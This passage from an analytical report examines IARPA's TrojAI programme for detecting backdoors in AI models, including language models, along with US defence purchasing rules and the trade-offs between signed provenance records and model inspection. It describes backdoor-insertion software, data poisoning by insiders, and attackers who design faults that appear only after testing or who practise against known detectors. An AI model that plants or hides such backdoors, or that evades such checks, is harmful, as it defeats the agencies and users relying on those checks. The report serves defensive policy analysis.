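In May 2025, NIST also released the evaluators' leftover models in a public Google Drive folder, with a warning that they "should not be considered high quality". They still have some research value, since the evaluators used a few of them to test detectors on weak backdoors.

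*The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020), listed in Appendix A of the final report, describes open-source software for putting backdoors into models. This software may be the most useful item for a buyer. If TrojAI's datasets don't include the right architecture, a buyer could try to use it to make the labelled models that weight analysis needs. But the paper predates TrojAI's work on large language models.

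The rest of the appendix lists papers by the performers and evaluators. At least eight present new backdoor attacks, including *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* and *Dormant Neural Trojans*, even though the 2019 announcement barred performers from researching new attacks. IARPA may have relaxed the rule, or the researchers may have used other grants for that work.

### A "massive scientific impact"

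Kristopher Reese, TrojAI's last programme manager, said in early 2025 that the programme's teams had produced a little over 150 publications and that its data seemed to have become a standard for research on poisoning attacks. He was speaking in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*.

The number of publications doesn't measure how much anybody used the research. Some of the papers in the appendix, such as *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* and *Long Expressive Memory for Sequence Modeling*, appear from their titles to have little to do with backdoors.

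Reese's example of outside use is better evidence. The Alan Turing Institute, which had no part in TrojAI, used the data to develop a kind of firewall for reinforcement learning models and presented the work at Black Hat, a security conference. But one example doesn't show that the data has become a standard, and SIGNAL Media gives no figures for citations or downloads.

In the more modest final report, a year later, Reese and colleagues write that they engaged the research community less than they had hoped, though researchers around the world had used the datasets. The two accounts are compatible, because anybody could download a dataset, but to compete on the leaderboard a team had to package its detector and get it to run unattended on NIST's server.

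The claim about a standard is weakest for large language models, of which TrojAI released only 194. Microsoft's team made nearly all the backdoored models it used to test its scanner, and ToxScreen is a separate, larger collection. But Microsoft did compare its scanner with BAIT, a TrojAI method, so in this area the programme's methods may have been used more widely than its data.

It is also hard to say whether the results were worth the money, because neither IARPA's programme page nor the final report's summary and conclusions give a total cost for TrojAI. Federal contract records might show how much each team received.

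### Does any agency run the detectors?

The final report has a section on TrojAI's commercial and governmental impact, but that section is mostly about the damage a backdoor could do. In it, Reese and colleagues don't name any agency that runs the detectors on models it acquires, or any product based on the detectors.

In the interview, Reese said he hoped to see a commercial or government "anti-virus" for AI models already in use, but he did not know whether any of the teams would start companies. Microsoft's scanner is close to what he had in mind, but Microsoft released it as research.

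An intelligence agency could be running the detectors without announcing it, so public silence is weak evidence that agencies aren't using them. Agencies do talk publicly about buying technology faster. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said in 2026 that a new purchasing framework was meant to complete most commercial technology purchases within six months, and that the agency had made nearly 400 in the months since it started, according to FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*. A quick scan of a model's weights would easily fit that schedule, but investigating the false alarms might take too long.

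NIST, which houses the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release under agreements with the companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It is unclear from the quoted terms whether this includes the weights, which most of TrojAI's detectors need. The agreements don't require NIST to publish its findings, so an agency buying one of these models might learn nothing from NIST's tests.

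### What the purchasing rules require

Congress sets policy for the Pentagon each year in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, has two sections on subjects close to TrojAI's.

Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a policy on the security of its AI systems. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists the threats the policy must address, including model tampering, supply chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", which hide malicious code in a model's file. The policy must also set standards for testing and auditing systems to protect them against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". A backdoor fits that description, and the Pentagon could choose to scan for one or rely on access controls and monitoring.

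The Pentagon also had to review its existing practices and report the gaps to Congress by 31 August 2026. It had not yet submitted the report three weeks before the deadline, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and to write it into its contract rules, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The framework must cover poisoned data and tampering, and it protects a model's weights, its source code, the data used to develop it and the methods used to build it. The section doesn't entitle the Pentagon to receive any of these from the contractor, so the Pentagon could still lack the training data, as TrojAI assumed a buyer would.

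Neither section mentions backdoors or triggers, and neither requires anybody to inspect a model for them.

The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of any new security requirement against how much it would slow AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect the Pentagon to favour speed. They cite a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

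Another part of the act, section 1533, requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems with a standard framework. A backdoor scan would fit naturally in that framework, but Congress left most of its content to the Pentagon. The framework isn't due until June 2027 and the assessments until January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year in the department, and that systems used only for research or testing don't count. The threshold excludes a model with 20 users in a sensitive job, which a targeted attacker might prefer.

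The act's clearest rule on third-party models bans certain foreign AI products, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. A ban is much easier to enforce than an inspection, and it covers every model from a banned company, whether or not the model has a backdoor. But it does nothing about an insider at an American company, and it could miss a banned model that somebody has fine-tuned and published under another name.

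The act provides for intelligence-agency policies on testing AI for nine qualities, including performance, safety, fairness and trustworthiness, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Security isn't one of the nine, though "trustworthiness" could be read to include it. The agencies' chief information officer must also write model contract terms on data rights and on reducing dependence on proprietary information. These terms might help an agency get the files it needs for an inspection.

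Section 6602 also promotes the sharing of AI systems between intelligence agencies, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025). When several agencies share a system, one scan can serve them all, but a backdoor that the scan misses can affect them all too. The preceding section is headed "Artificial Intelligence security guidance" in the text published by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025), and guidance is normally advice rather than a condition of purchase.

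The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, contains the strongest language. It directs national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that US personnel depend on. A backdoor can give someone this power, so the memorandum in effect forbids backdoors in such systems.

The memorandum is less strict about how agencies should obtain this assurance, allowing "contractual clauses or other means". A vendor can sign such a contract without knowing that somebody poisoned its training data. The memorandum also calls for testing and verification, but its assurance clause doesn't specify any test for backdoors. That clause may be aimed mainly at vendors that withdraw or restrict their service, since it followed a February dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over contract terms.

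The same memorandum gave agencies 120 days, until early October, to change their purchasing procedures so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. ExecutiveGov reported that in July the House intelligence committee approved a bill for fiscal year 2027 that would significantly increase funding for access to such models. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the draft defence bills for that year provide for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon. If Congress keeps that provision and someone is looking for backdoors, the reports could become the first official record of suspected cases.

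### The final report's advice

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a red team or a certifying body test AI models before using them in critical systems. Because no single defence is enough, they also recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, input filters, ordinary cybersecurity, and monitoring for odd behaviour once the model is in use.

This advice is sensible but hard for most buyers to follow. A small agency can't keep a team of backdoor specialists, and it would need a new set of labelled models for each architecture it used. A certifying body could do this work once for everybody. In the interview, Reese imagined an "Underwriters Lab" for AI that could also help the government assess models offered by industry. The name refers to the American organisation that tests electrical goods for safety.

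Unlike a maker of electrical goods, someone planting a backdoor has a reason to design a fault that appears only after the test, and can practise against any detector the lab is known to use. The lab could keep some of its tests secret, as NIST did with its hidden models, and change them regularly. It would also have to inspect a model again each time the vendor updated it.

Reese and colleagues also mention dangers outside the model. A company might train on a dataset with a name much like a trusted one's, or misconfigure a cloud platform and thereby let a stranger alter its models. An employee with legitimate access can insert a backdoor more easily than an outsider can. Scanning the finished model is a late and unreliable defense against any of these.

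### Signed records and what they miss

The main alternative to inspecting a model is checking a signed record of where it came from. The publisher runs the model's file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number, often 256 bits long. Changing a single weight gives a completely different number, and finding another file with the same number is practically impossible. The publisher then signs the number with a secret key. Anyone with a copy of the file can recompute the hash and check the signature with the publisher's public key.

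A fuller record can also cover the model's history, with separate hashes for the original model, the fine-tuning data and the result. Suppose an agency buys a translation model that a contractor fine-tuned from an open-weight one. If a hacker replaces the file on the contractor's server, the new file doesn't match the recorded hash and the agency finds out at once. But if one of the contractor's employees slips poisoned documents into the fine-tuning data, every hash still matches, because the record shows which data the contractor used, not whether it was safe.

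| What happened | Signed record | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker altered the model after release | catches it | may catch it |
| Somebody published an altered copy under a similar name | catches it if the buyer checks whose signature it is | may catch it |
| An outsider poisoned the training data | misses it | may catch it |
| The vendor planted the backdoor | misses it | may catch it |
| An attacker stole the vendor's signing key | misses it | may catch it |
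| Nobody tampered with the model, but it has a natural trojan | gives no alarm | may give a false alarm |

The table makes inspection look better than it is, because "may catch it" covers everything from near-perfect detection to guessing. A signature check is reliable for the problems it covers. If the hashes don't match, the files are different, although the cause could be an incomplete download. But when backdoors are rare, most of a detector's alarms are false.

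An agency choosing where to start should probably start with signatures. They require few resources, and checking one takes about as long as reading the file. They detect altered copies of well-known models, which someone can make without access to the original developer. They do not help against a dishonest or compromised developer, the case TrojAI was set up to address.

The two methods also work well together. A detector can use a reliable record of the original model to identify which weights to subtract. An inspector who later finds a backdoor in a published model can use records to find other models built from it. A certifying body could also sign the hash of each model it inspects, so that buyers can confirm they have the same file.

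Neither method helps much if a customer only sends queries to a vendor's server. The vendor could also change the model from one day to the next. The customer would need the vendor, or an inspector with access to the vendor's systems, to vouch for what was running.

A 2025 information sheet from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommends verifying the origin of data when collecting it, according to ExecutiveGov. This helps a model's builder more than its buyer, unless the builder passes on its records of where the data came from.

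### Who continues the work

Reese and colleagues write that it feels as if TrojAI "is ending too soon", but that other DARPA and IARPA programmes, which they don't name, are looking to continue the work.

Neither of the obvious successors, BENGAL and SABER, directly replaces the intelligence-agency research. BENGAL studies faults in language models but doesn't require a search for hidden triggers, and SABER's red team attacks whole military systems. DARPA may have a closer successor that isn't named in the final report.

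Besides AI agents and larger language models, the final report lists audio and speech models and reasoning models as areas that TrojAI barely covered or didn't cover at all, though audio was one of the six example stages in the 2019 announcement. The report also calls for methods that can prove a backdoor is gone and better ways to distinguish planted backdoors from natural ones.

IARPA's new AI programmes go in another direction. Smith describes the five that it launched in April 2026:

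- ARCADE is an assistant for designing electrical circuits.
- COSMIC combines commercial satellite data with other sources to answer intelligence questions.
- DECIPHER interprets slang and coded language.
- LocUS works out where somebody filmed a video from its sounds and images.
- MOVES assesses neurological conditions from video.

All five use AI to produce intelligence or speed up technical work.

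The new programmes also use different contracts. TrojAI was basic research, and university groups did much of it. The new programmes use prototype agreements, which require a project to meet at least one of three conditions: a non-profit research institution or a company that doesn't usually work for the Pentagon has a significant role, all the significant non-government participants are small businesses or such companies, or at least a third of the costs come from outside the federal government. In the agency's launch notice (IARPA, 2026), officials describe the aim as closing the gap between emerging technology and its practical use. This approach might suit a mature backdoor scanner quite well, but probably not research on why backdoors in large models are so hard to find.

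### IARPA in late 2026

Russell Miller became IARPA's director in December 2025. IARPA's *Leadership* lists his priorities as advanced sensing and processing, "applied SI" (probably "super intelligence", a term the administration favours), microelectronics, commercial space, open-source intelligence and "other priorities". AI model security isn't listed, though it could come under "other priorities". Miller also wants IARPA to become the authority on the intelligence agencies' advanced technology needs. In that role, it could promote backdoor checks across all of them.

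IARPA's parent office has meanwhile shrunk. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced a plan called ODNI 2.0 to cut the office's workforce by nearly half, according to MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs*. By July 2026 the office had little more than half of the roughly 2,000 employees it had in early 2025, according to congressional aides cited in The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. Many of those who left in the latest cuts were officers returning to their home agencies. It is unclear how many of the losses were at IARPA.

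IARPA's parent office has fewer people than when TrojAI ended, and it may face more cuts. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed limiting the office to 650 full-time employees. However, its new director, Jay Clayton, gained more say over national AI policy when he took on the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).
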